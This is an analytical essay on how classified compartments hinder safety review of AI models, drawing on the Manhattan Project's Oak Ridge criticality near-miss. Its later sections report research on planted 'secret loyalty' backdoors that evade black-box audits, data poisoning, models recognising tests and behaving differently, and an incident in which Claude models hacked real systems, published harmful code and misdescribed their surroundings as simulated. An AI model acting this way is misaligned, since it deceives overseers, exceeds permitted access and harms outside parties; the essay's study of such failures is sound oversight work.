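# Reviewing AI Safety Evidence in Classified Programs Divided by Need-to-Know

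## How secret programs divide knowledge

Governments usually rank technical secrets by the harm their release would do. They also divide the secrets up, so that two people with the same clearance level may have access to quite different information. In the United States, this practice of dividing secrets goes back at least to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb.

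Dividing knowledge makes a safety reviewer's job harder. A safety reviewer judges whether evidence shows that a system is safe enough, and does not answer to the team that built it. The reviewer needs facts from across the program, but the work is organized to keep those facts apart. This problem now affects artificial intelligence (AI). Commercial AI models already run on the US government's classified networks, and some advisers to Congress want the government to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at every kind of mental work.

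### Levels of secrecy

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of classification. Officials mark information Confidential if they could reasonably expect its release to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage". They must be able to identify or describe the damage.

Top Secret is the highest classification level. People who say "above Top Secret" usually mean a *compartment*, a body of secret information with its own list of people admitted to it. Compartments restrict access separately from the levels, so a Secret document inside one can be harder to get access to than a Top Secret document outside.

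### One request for one report

A hypothetical reviewer at the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which administration documents from 2026 call the Department of War) has a Top Secret clearance. She must judge whether an AI model is safe to use in a military planning tool, and she asks for one document, a Top Secret test report held in a compartment.

Her clearance is an official finding that the government may trust her with secrets up to a stated level. An agency head or a designee made that finding and could have declined to. She has also signed a nondisclosure agreement, which the order requires of everyone, but neither the clearance nor the agreement entitles her to see any particular secret.

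The next requirement is need-to-know, a decision by whoever holds the information that a cleared person requires it for an assigned task. The manager of the test team has to confirm who she is, check her clearance and decide whether her task requires this report. The manager can refuse, perhaps sincerely, because her task concerns the planning tool and the report concerns the model's handling of intelligence data. But the manager may work for the program under review and may be unable to see her other evidence. A manager in that position is poorly placed to judge what the report would add to it.

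Even with the manager's approval, she still has to be *read in*, or formally admitted to the compartment, usually after a briefing and another signed agreement. The official who controls the list can refuse even though she has met the other two conditions. For special-access programs, one family of compartments, the order requires that the number of people with ordinary access be "reasonably small".

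A test team willing to share everything it has may still have to leave out part of its report. If the report has an annex from an intelligence agency, that agency may have marked the annex so that nobody can pass it to another agency without its consent. The Obama administration counted the whole Pentagon as a single agency for this rule, so the marking generally restricts sharing between departments, such as from the Central Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon.

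A reviewer still faces restrictions after she gains access. Her notes must carry forward the markings of the documents she drew on, so she cannot freely discuss them with a colleague who reviews a neighbouring compartment. Her work also involves putting facts together, and officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if the combination reveals a connection that meets the standard for secrecy and that the separate facts do not reveal.

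The order contains some protections against abuse. It forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment, and it requires agencies to protect from retribution people who challenge a classification. But that challenge is open to "authorized holders" of the information, so it is little use to a reviewer who never received the document. In an emergency, an agency head can also authorize disclosure to someone not otherwise eligible, to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, but a suspicion that a model might misbehave next year would be unlikely to qualify.

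### The kinds of compartment

*Sensitive compartmented information* is classified intelligence about or derived from intelligence sources, methods or analysis. The Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies, oversees the systems that control access to it. People with access generally read it in secure rooms where they may not bring a phone.

A *special-access program* (SAP) has access limits and safeguards that exceed those normal for its classification level. Unless the president authorizes someone else, only six officials or their principal deputies may create one: the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general, and the heads of the Defense, State, Homeland Security and Energy departments. They need either a statute that requires the program or a specific finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules would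 not protect it. The order requires them to keep the number of such programs to "an absolute minimum".

These programs differ in how much outsiders may know. The government admits that an *acknowledged* program exists but keeps the details secret. It hides even the existence of an *unacknowledged* program, so a reviewer may not know there is anything to ask for. A *waived* program is an unacknowledged one that the Secretary of Defense has exempted from the usual written reports to Congress.

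The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* section, which covers the Pentagon, requires the secretary of defense to report to the defense committees each year. The report must briefly describe every special access program in the budget and give its main milestones and costs, but it need not include safety findings. The secretary may omit information, case by case, after deciding that including it would harm national security, but must then give it to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The section counts the defense subcommittees as committees, so the secretary must give the omitted information to at most twelve of the 535 voting members of Congress. Separate rules govern auditors' access to these programs.

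*Restricted Data* is older than the other categories and is defined by a statute, the Atomic Energy Act. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy. People call this information "born secret" because the law treats it as secret from the moment it is created, without an official having to classify it, unless the government has removed it from the category. The Energy Department, which is responsible for the weapons' design, issues its own clearances for Restricted Data. If an AI model is tested on nuclear weapon design and answers well, its answers could therefore be Restricted Data, and the people reviewing the test would need access to that category.

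### What compartments protect

There is a serious argument for dividing knowledge this way, though some of it is surely bureaucratic obstruction. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the broad aim of classification as reducing the chance that people or foreign nations will access government information without authorization and use it to do harm. Compartments serve that aim in two ways.

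Dividing knowledge reduces the number of people who could leak a given secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows it independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a year. With 50 people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5 percent. With 1,000 people, it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. The real odds are unknown and people's lapses are not independent, but the risk does rise with the number of people who know the secret.

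Compartments also limit how much each leak can reveal. If a program splits its secrets evenly among ten compartments, a spy, a careless employee or a hacked computer in one of them can expose only a tenth of the secrets. Giving a reviewer *cross-compartment access*, meaning admission to all the compartments that bear on a review, weakens this protection. That reviewer could expose the secrets in all of them, and foreign intelligence services would presumably take an interest in that person.

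The problem is worse for AI because of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. A program can divide a bomber's drawings among its staff, so that someone who steals the drawings for one part still cannot build the bomber. It cannot divide weights this way, because a working model needs all of them. Anyone who copies the complete set has the finished model and needs only the software and enough computers to run it. The files can run to terabytes, but copying them would be trivial for a person with unrestricted access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The program can still limit who has access to the files.

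In Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for dividing knowledge about AI very strictly. He says thousands of people across the leading AI companies had access to the most important secrets, though probably only dozens at a given company needed the key details of a given breakthrough. He wants security clearances, constant monitoring, "rigid information siloing" and a rule that several people must approve before anyone runs code. He accepts that this would slow research down, but thinks losing 10 percent of speed is far better than losing the whole lead to theft. He also argues that tight security would help safety, because a thief can strip out a model's safeguards and a country with a secure lead has more time to be careful.

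There is a strong case for guarding a model's weights but a weaker one for keeping reviewers out, because reviewers can see evidence about a model without being able to copy it. Sella Nevo, who led a study of weight security at the research organization RAND, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI labs would not require direct access to the full weights of the most advanced model. A reviewer could likewise question a model, or have measurements run on a guarded machine, without taking the weights away. Some risk would remain, since people can partly copy a model by training a smaller one to imitate its answers. Work rules can also constrain insiders while still letting them do their jobs. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a trove of National Security Agency files in 2013, the agency began to require two authorized people to sign off on decisions about sensitive data and on high-risk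 tasks.

### Why a safety reviewer has to combine

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British regulators have long asked the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms for them. Test results become a safety case only when someone explains why they, together with everything else known about the system, support the claim.

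The planning tool's safety case might claim that the model will not give commanders dangerously wrong advice. The test team has a good score to support this, but only the people who trained the model can tell whether the test questions were in its training data, in which case the score may reflect memory. A third team, which studies the model's internals (its weights and the computations it performs when it runs), might have found signs that the model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them. The officers who will use the tool know that it will connect to live data the testers never had. Each group could honestly report that it had found no problem in its own material and the overall claim could still be false, so someone has to compare the evidence from all of them.

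*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) builds this need into its design for a hypothetical US government project. The project could not pass certain checkpoints without a safety case. Its technical teams would have to report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed any of the worrying abilities on a list. The reports would go to the project's leaders, an internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that the technical teams will be the first to know of a danger because they work directly with the models.

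This plan draws on interviews with experts, but nobody has tried it. It is also hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's. Both describe how a government might run AGI development, but this plan calls for information to reach people outside the technical teams quickly, while Aschenbrenner's calls for sharing as little as possible. A project could adopt both only by deciding in advance which reviewers count as needing to know.

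### What exists in December 2026

The best-known official proposal for such a project is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second condition is much stricter than the first. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. The recommendation's two specific steps are long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating, which gives a project priority for supplies. Neither step addresses who would check the program's safety.

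As far as press reports show, the government has not publicly taken up the idea. The "Super Intelligence Force" that President Donald Trump announced on October 4, 2026, might look similar, but *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (ABC News, 2026) describes a task force that coordinates federal efforts. It has four leaders and no budget or statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

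The Genesis Mission comes closer in scale. Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026) reports that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to this program, led by the Energy Department, which uses AI to speed up research across 278 projects. US officials have compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese account of the program, notes that its purpose is not to train a bigger chatbot. Universities lead 168 of the projects, which the department chose from more than 5,000 applications, so the program seems unlikely to be a secret race to AGI.

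The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no such project exists, because the government can hide the existence of an unacknowledged program. A project on the commission's scale would need enormous data centers, which are harder to hide than a budget line. That is some reason to doubt that a secret project exists, but it doesn't rule one out.

Makers of commercial models, by contrast, have said publicly that their models are used on classified networks. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that national security agencies were already using versions of its Claude models in classified settings. A year later, Trump issued a directive to speed up the adoption of AI across those agencies and update the rules for overseeing it (Edwards, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, 2026). When an agency uses a commercial model, knowledge is first divided between the company, which knows how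 it trained the model, and the agency, which knows what it is using the model for.

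## What compartments did to safety in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, the Army officer who directed the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1946, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. The distance between sites also helped him limit what people knew. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bomb, while plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for it and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. The museum describes Groves as the only person who knew about the entire project.

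Groves feared that an enemy spy network could piece the project together from stray phrases, names and places. Construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges and learned only what their tasks required, while senior scientists wore white ones. By 1945 Oak Ridge had about 4,900 civilian guards, 750 military police and more than 400 other law officers, or roughly one for every twelve residents, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *75 years of science and technology*. Residents also watched each other. Ray Smith, historian of the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, tells of a man who said at a postwar club meeting that he had been required to write down any talk he heard about the project and mail it to the "ACME Finance Company". If he heard nothing all week, he mailed a blank card. About half the people in the room had done the same.

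More than 22,000 people worked at Y-12, which used electromagnets to enrich uranium. The historian Smith estimates that only about 100 of them, the chemists, knew that the material was uranium. Gladys Owens, who had adjusted the controls of the separating machines during the war, came back in 2004 and asked Smith to show her what she had been doing.

### The uranium at Oak Ridge

Even the chemists did not know a fact they needed to handle the uranium safely. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Y-12 was built to raise that share, and its chemists repeatedly dissolved and purified the uranium during the process.

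The best-known account of what happened next is *Los Alamos From Below*, by Richard Feynman, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos. Feynman says the Oak Ridge staff could not correctly measure how much uranium-235 their samples contained, although Los Alamos kept sending instructions. Emilio Segrè, who led a research group at Los Alamos, insisted on going to watch them work. The Army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place, but eventually let him go. At the plant he saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified. They said they would, and had not considered that it might explode until he asked.

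The Army had considered the danger but underestimated it. Its officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, which Feynman remembered as about 20 kilograms, and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much purified material. But that figure was for dry metal, and they did not know that a much smaller amount could sustain a chain reaction in water.

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. The reaction sustains itself, or becomes *critical*, when on average one of these splits another nucleus. In a small lump of metal, too many neutrons escape through the surface for this to happen. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share escapes. The critical mass is the smallest mass at which the reaction sustains itself. Water lowers that mass considerably because its hydrogen slows neutrons, and slow neutrons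 are far more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235.

Feynman later gave the Oak Ridge engineers a rule for this, which Galison (1998), in *Feynman's War*, takes from Feynman's wartime reports. A system is critical when

2.15 × U × F = 1

Here U is the fraction of fast neutrons that slow down to the speed of their surroundings, F is the fraction of those slow neutrons that cause a fission, and 2.15 is the average number of new fast neutrons that Feynman counted per fission. The reaction keeps going if U times F reaches 1 ÷ 2.15, or about 0.47, which means that about 47 of every 100 new neutrons slow down inside the tank and split a nucleus. Adding cadmium, a metal that absorbs slow neutrons, lowers F and makes the tank safer.

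A bare sphere of pure uranium-235 metal becomes critical at 46.36 kilograms on current nuclear data, according to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021). Los Alamos scientists estimated about 60 kilograms in March 1943, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021). A bomb can use less uranium than a bare sphere needs because its casing reflects neutrons back into the metal.

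*Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* lists an accident at Y-12 in June 1958, when wash water ran into a uranium nitrate solution and the mixture went critical with 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235 in 56 liters of water. That is about 5 percent of the figure for bare metal, and even less could go critical in a tank with a shape more favorable to a chain reaction.

Feynman's 1944 storage limits, which Galison also reports, show why Segrè asked about the purified material. The plant could safely store any quantity of natural uranium. At 5 percent uranium-235, it could keep up to 30 pounds (about 14 kilograms) in water, and at 50 percent only 350 grams, unless it added cadmium. These limits included a safety margin, so they are lower than the critical masses. The workers had been practicing with material that could not go critical. The same habits would become dangerous as the enrichment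 rose, and the workers could not tell this from the liquid's appearance.

### The second room

After Segrè's discovery, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, telegraphed him to go through the entire plant and note where uranium was supposed to collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely collect in one place. Robert Christy's group worked on solutions, and Feynman's worked on dry powder in boxes. Christy was a good choice because he had made the first estimate of the uranium needed to run the Water Boiler, a small Los Alamos reactor fueled by uranium dissolved in water. So the project had people who understood uranium in water, but they were in New Mexico, far from the chemists in Tennessee.

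Christy caught pneumonia, and Feynman went to Oak Ridge in his place. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed big lots of boxes in one room but had missed another lot just across the wall in the next room. Neutrons from one lot can pass through an ordinary wall and cause fissions in the other, so an inspector who checked each room separately could have approved two lots that were unsafe together.

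Putting cadmium in the solutions and spacing out the boxes was a fairly easy remedy, but deciding how much to explain to the staff was harder. An Army lieutenant told Feynman that the colonel in charge wanted him to give the staff their instructions without telling them how neutrons work. Feynman replied that people could not follow rules they did not understand. Using words Oppenheimer had given him in case the right people did not attend, he added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel asked for five minutes to think and then agreed. Feynman taught the engineers what he called "elementary stuff at Los Alamos", none of which they had heard before.

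Feynman had a good argument for explaining the reasons. Galison lists some of the hazards Feynman warned about: a flood could lower the critical mass, someone could stack boxes too closely, and water could turn hot uranium chloride into an oxide, removing the chlorine that helped keep it safe. Writing a rule for every such case in advance would be hard. Staff who knew the physics could work out new cases themselves, and some soon did. In November 1944 an Army officer, John Ruhoff, made his own estimates for a set of waste tanks and suggested coating them with cadmium.

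Feynman checked the tanks and found that they did not need the precaution. The designers had set a safe mass by assuming that surrounding water would send back 80 percent of the neutrons that escaped from a tank. Feynman calculated that the neighboring tanks would send back at most 20 percent and the floor and ceilings about 40 percent, for a total of at most 60 percent. Sharing knowledge had led to an unnecessary precaution, but it had also given the plant someone who could help check whether the precaution was needed.

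Plant engineers also redesigned the process so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. When they showed Feynman the blueprints, he pointed at a symbol he did not recognize and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. He expected them to say the symbol was a window. They traced the pipes and told him he was right. He had found the flaw by luck, but the engineers could now see why it mattered.

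### How far the story holds up

Feynman told this story to entertain, but Galison, working from declassified papers, confirms much of it. Christy fell ill in April 1944, and Feynman inspected the plant, wrote his report overnight and presented it on April 25. His audience included a Lieutenant Zumwalt, whom Feynman names as his escort, and Colonel K. D. Nichols, who was presumably the colonel at the window. Feynman kept advising the Oak Ridge engineers until September 1945. The boxes behind the wall and the five-minute decision rest on Feynman's memory.

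Segrè (1993) remembered the start differently in *A Mind Always in Motion*, and he does not mention the faulty measurements. He says Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge immediately, with his colleague Richard Dodson, because nobody had checked whether uranium might build up there and start a reaction. They had orders not to reveal secrets, but Segrè thought stretching the rules was better than risking a nuclear disaster. He says they found and corrected several dangerous spots, and he blames compartmentalization for the local chemists' failure to consider the danger.

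Feynman and Segrè may have been describing different stages of the same episode, since Feynman also says that Oppenheimer ordered a full inspection. But the difference affects what the episode teaches about safety review. If Feynman is right, the project found the hazard by luck, during a visit about something else. If Segrè is right, someone at Los Alamos realized that nobody had checked the plant and sent people to do it, which would be a reason to give a few people a wide view even inside a heavily divided program.

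Feynman also said that the plant would have blown up if nobody had paid attention, which is probably an exaggeration. The 1958 accident caused no physical damage to the plant. The more likely result in 1944 was a burst of radiation that could kill the people nearby, as Feynman says elsewhere. The danger may also have been some months away, because by his account Y-12 was only beginning to produce tiny amounts of enriched uranium when Segrè first visited.

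### The colloquium and the Navy

Los Alamos was the main exception to Groves's rule. By June 1943 Oppenheimer had opened written material to anyone it would help work more effectively or keep secrets more easily, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. The laboratory also started a technical colloquium, which became weekly. Groves complained that it involved too much discussion of the overall project, and Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting the scientific staff but not the technicians.

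The colloquium might not have exposed the danger at Oak Ridge. Groves still forbade discussion of engineering details and production schedules there, although Los Alamos needed this information. Physicists who understood slow neutrons could therefore have met every week without hearing how Y-12 stored its uranium. Openness inside Los Alamos helped people solve the problems they knew about, but the information about the tanks and boxes was held at another site.

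Excluding the technicians also hurt the work. When Feynman took over a group that ran calculations on IBM machines, the young soldiers who operated them did not know what the numbers meant. Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to tell them. The group had solved three problems in the previous nine months. It solved nine in the next three, a ninefold increase in pace. Feynman credits the explanation, but the group had also changed leaders and learned to run several problems at once, so the effect of the explanation alone is unclear.

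The Navy's work on thermal diffusion is another case in which separation may have delayed the project. Thermal diffusion enriches uranium by using a temperature difference to draw the lighter atoms toward the warmer side. The Navy pursued it apart from the main project until 1944, when the Army built a thermal diffusion plant, S-50, at Oak Ridge. Earlier contact might have let the Army judge the method sooner. This example is evidence about speed rather than safety, and the need-to-know rule may not have been the only cause of any delay, since the Army and Navy had separate chains of command.

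### How much the case can prove

Overall, the project had a good accident record for its time. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Safety* (2014) reports 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries between January 1943 and June 1945, a rate about 62 percent below that of private industry. The National Safety Council gave the project an award for this record, which is evidence against the view that compartments made the whole project unusually dangerous.

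The record is weaker evidence about nuclear hazards, however. A count of deaths and disabling injuries leaves out near misses, so a plant that narrowly avoided a criticality accident looks the same as one never at risk. It also leaves out illnesses that appeared years later. Stafford Warren, the project's medical chief, thought normal industrial practice was good enough and wanted special standards only after proof of prompt, clear-cut harm. The museum points out that many fatal radiation injuries never produce such early, clear signs.

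The count also stops before two deaths at Los Alamos that weaken the opposite view, that openness would have kept people safe. Otto Frisch, who had led experiments there with nearly critical assemblies of uranium, described both deaths in a 1969 speech, reprinted by Kimpland, Grove and colleagues (2021) in *Critical Assemblies*. Harry Daghlian was working alone at night, against the rules, when a block of neutron-reflecting material slipped from his hands. Louis Slotin was holding two pieces of nuclear material apart with a makeshift tool, perhaps a screwdriver, when the tool slipped. Both men had worked on Frisch's experiment and knew the physics well, and Fermi had warned Slotin that he had perhaps an even chance of surviving the work. They needed safer equipment and somebody able to stop them, rather than more information, and later nuclear safety boards were partly meant to meet those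 needs.

Y-12's later history supports the same conclusion. Researchers at Oak Ridge began studying criticality safety in late 1945, according to Y-12's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*, but the 1958 accident at Y-12 still happened.

The near miss at Oak Ridge is enough on its own to establish that a divided program can hide a deadly hazard from everyone who works beside it. It is also good evidence of how this can happen. The Army's safety judgment was wrong because the officers who made it had the figure for metal but not the physics of solutions. Being more careful with the facts they had would not have helped them much.

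But we cannot infer from a single case how often compartments hide hazards or how many accidents they cause. We remember this one partly because a famous physicist told it well. Other hazards may have gone unnoticed, and other plants may have operated safely under the same rule. We also can't be sure that the staff at Oak Ridge would have found the problem in time if everyone had been free to talk, because somebody would still have had to think to ask about water.

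Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, stresses that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many critical components in the project. That helps explain why Groves would compartmentalize even when scientists complained. Apart from any fear of spies, a manager who has to coordinate builders, chemical companies and the Army as well as physicists may want each group to concentrate on its own part, an attitude the museum sums up as "Stick to your knitting!"

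The fear of spies was justified as well. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about atomic weapon design. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, gave it data on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core. The Department of Energy notes that neither knew about the other, and that Hall's material helped to confirm what Fuchs had supplied. Both worked at Los Alamos, the site where Groves had allowed the most discussion.

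Fuchs's spying is the best evidence from the project in favor of compartments, although it is hard to say how many secrets a stricter rule would have protected. He worked on the bomb's design, so he would have needed to know much of it under any rule. Stricter limits might have kept him from learning about other people's work, but they would also have reduced the exchange of ideas that Oppenheimer thought the laboratory needed.

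The Oak Ridge engineers, though, needed far less information than Fuchs had. They needed to know that water makes a small amount of uranium-235 dangerous, that cadmium reduces that danger, and that neighboring lots affect each other. They did not need to know the bomb's design or attend the colloquium. Groves could have told them those facts when the plant opened and kept the rest of his rule.

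## The evidence a reviewer needs and who holds it

The Army officers who thought Oak Ridge was safe were missing one fact, the effect of water on uranium. A reviewer of a classified AI model could miss something just as important in the model's training data, its internals, its test results or the plans for using it.

Published safety arguments already draw on this range of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden *misalignment*, meaning aims or habits that their developers did not intend. It bases this partly on the training processes the company used and partly on tests of the models' behavior. A separate part covers how the models are used, because Anthropic expects different risks when its own staff use them than when customers do. Anthropic can put this argument together because it trains, tests and uses its own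 models, whereas in a classified program a different organization may do each of those jobs.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on how to investigate AI failures, describes how evidence is usually divided. The model's owner has the weights, training data and training records. An organization that deploys somebody else's model has the logs, the instructions it gave the model and the documents the model can look up. An outside regulator usually has only the model's inputs and outputs, and depends on the owner for anything more. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) also points out that nobody sees everything, because outside researchers and users often observe behavior that does not appear in controlled tests.

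Compartments divide this evidence further. The table below lists its likely holders in a program like the one behind the hypothetical military planning tool. Real programs differ and rarely publish their arrangements.

| Evidence | Safety question | Likely holder | What a summary would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | What could the model have learned, including secrets, test answers and planted behavior? | The company, for general data; each compartment, for the classified material it supplied | A few harmful or secret documents among millions |
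| Model internals | Does the model work the way its answers suggest? | The company, or the small team that guards a classified copy | Which kinds of deception the measurements could detect |
| Test results | What did the model do, and under what conditions? | The test team, and often a contractor that built the test environment | Transcripts, network settings, missing runs and signs that the model recognized the test |
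| Deployment plans | Do the tests resemble the real use? | The unit that will use the model | Live data, exact instructions and safeguards that the unit has switched off |

### Searching the training data

A summary of the training data would probably list the sources, the amount of text from each and the filters the developers applied. A reviewer could use the summary to tell whether the training data covered nuclear engineering, but it would be much less useful for finding a few documents planted to change the model's behavior.

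Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how hard such changes are to find. They gave three sizes of an open model extra training to behave as an ordinary assistant with most users but secretly serve one politician's interests with certain others. The hidden behavior appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it and in no more than 2.5 percent of similar conversations without the trigger.

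They then tried to find the loyalty as an auditor who could question the model but not see its weights or training data. They used five techniques, including asking the model directly and writing the start of its answer for it. None revealed the loyalty in any of the models unless the auditor knew which politician it served. Knowing what triggered the loyalty did not help. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the highest success rate was 17 percent of attempts, on one of the models.

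Looking at the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read random samples of 100 training conversations and rate how worrying each one was. It picked out planted examples even when they made up about 3 percent of the data, though its ratings became less precise as the share fell.

Three percent is still a large share, and a random sample of 100 conversations would have only about a 4 percent chance of missing every planted example. But Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which about 250 planted documents were enough to install a hidden behavior in models with up to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. If somebody hid 250 documents in a set of one million, a random sample of 100 would have about a 2.5 percent chance of including any of them. A reviewer therefore needs a way to search the whole set, or to have someone she trusts search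 it.

In a classified program, there may be nobody who can run that search. The company might treat its general training data as a trade secret, and the compartment that supplied the classified material might be unable to show it to the company's engineers. Each could check its own part honestly and still miss a problem in the combination, such as a classified report that contains the answers to the test team's questions.

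### Looking inside the model

Reviewers who can only query a model have to infer how it works from its answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an earlier auditing game in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both, its success can't be attributed to the weights alone.

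Goyal and colleagues' own experiments do more to separate the effects. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how many queries each probe could make, how large it was and how much of the model's internals it could see, and tried this on three jobs:

- For estimating whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and larger probes helped more than access to the internals.
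- For catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access to the internals was decisive.
- For spotting lies by four large language models, access to one layer of the internals was crucial, and further layers were not.

These results suggest that a reviewer should insist on seeing the internals if she is worried that the model or its developer is misleading her, since extra test queries are a poor substitute. If she is worried about uneven error rates, a program could reasonably offer her more queries instead.

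The experiments on group differences and developer deception, though, used small classifiers far simpler than a commercial chatbot. The researchers also trained the probes on examples already labeled as honest or dishonest, which a reviewer of a secret program would seldom have. More access did not always help the probes detect kinds of lies that were absent from their training. Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison in which lie detectors that used a model's internals only weakly outperformed those that did not.

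If a team reports that it looked inside a model and found no deception, the reviewer can conclude little until she knows which kinds of lies the team's tools could detect and which version of the model it examined. If someone trains a classified copy further, the company's earlier measurements may no longer describe it, and the small team guarding the new weights may have no one who can repeat those measurements.

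### Why a good score is weak evidence

Suppose the test team reports that the model gave unsafe advice in 4 of 1,000 scenarios. That rate is a good guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings, and recent models often recognize when they are being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests advanced models before their release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it warns that people are losing some of their ability to catch misbehaving models. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, also gives this figure.

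An invented example shows how much this could distort a score. Suppose a model gives unsafe advice 10 percent of the time when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, the testers will see unsafe advice in

0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004

of their runs, or 4 in 1,000. Officers who use the same model for real planning, and give it no reason to suspect a test, would get unsafe advice 100 times in 1,000. The score would be accurate and would still understate the danger by a factor of 25.

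A model can also notice a test without changing its behavior, in which case the score is sound. The reviewer therefore needs to know how much the model's behavior changes when it notices a test, which the 96 percent figure does not show.

Anthropic has measured something closer to it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the company used tools that read a model's internals to check the transcripts of its automated behavior audits. The readings linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the choices changed, or whether they changed for the better. The 43 percent is lower than AISI's figure partly because it counts only cases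 where the awareness affected a choice.

These readings require access to the model's internals, so a reviewer who has only the scores would struggle to judge how far to trust them. The problem may be growing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that help people catch a model's misbehavior are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Classified programs may have an extra difficulty, because a test team that replaces secret documents with sanitized ones could make its tests easier for the model to recognize.

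### Transcripts and test settings

A reviewer who distrusts scores can ask for the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. Transcripts are much better evidence, but they can also mislead a reviewer who does not know how the testers set up the environment.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Irregular, an outside company that Anthropic named in its first disclosure in July, had built all of the environments.

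Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It published a package of harmful code on PyPI, a public site that supplies most software for the Python programming language, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's live database.

A reviewer with only the transcript would have seen a prompt that ruled out internet access, followed by repeated statements from the model that its surroundings were simulated. She could reasonably have concluded that the attack was part of the exercise. A reviewer with only the network settings would have known that the connection was open, but not that a model had used it. Somebody had to compare the transcript with the settings to learn that the model had attacked real companies.

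Anthropic had both and still misjudged the incidents at first. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the real internet a simulation. By September it had concluded that it relied too heavily on the models' own accounts, and that the models' reasoning had been biased toward continuing the task.

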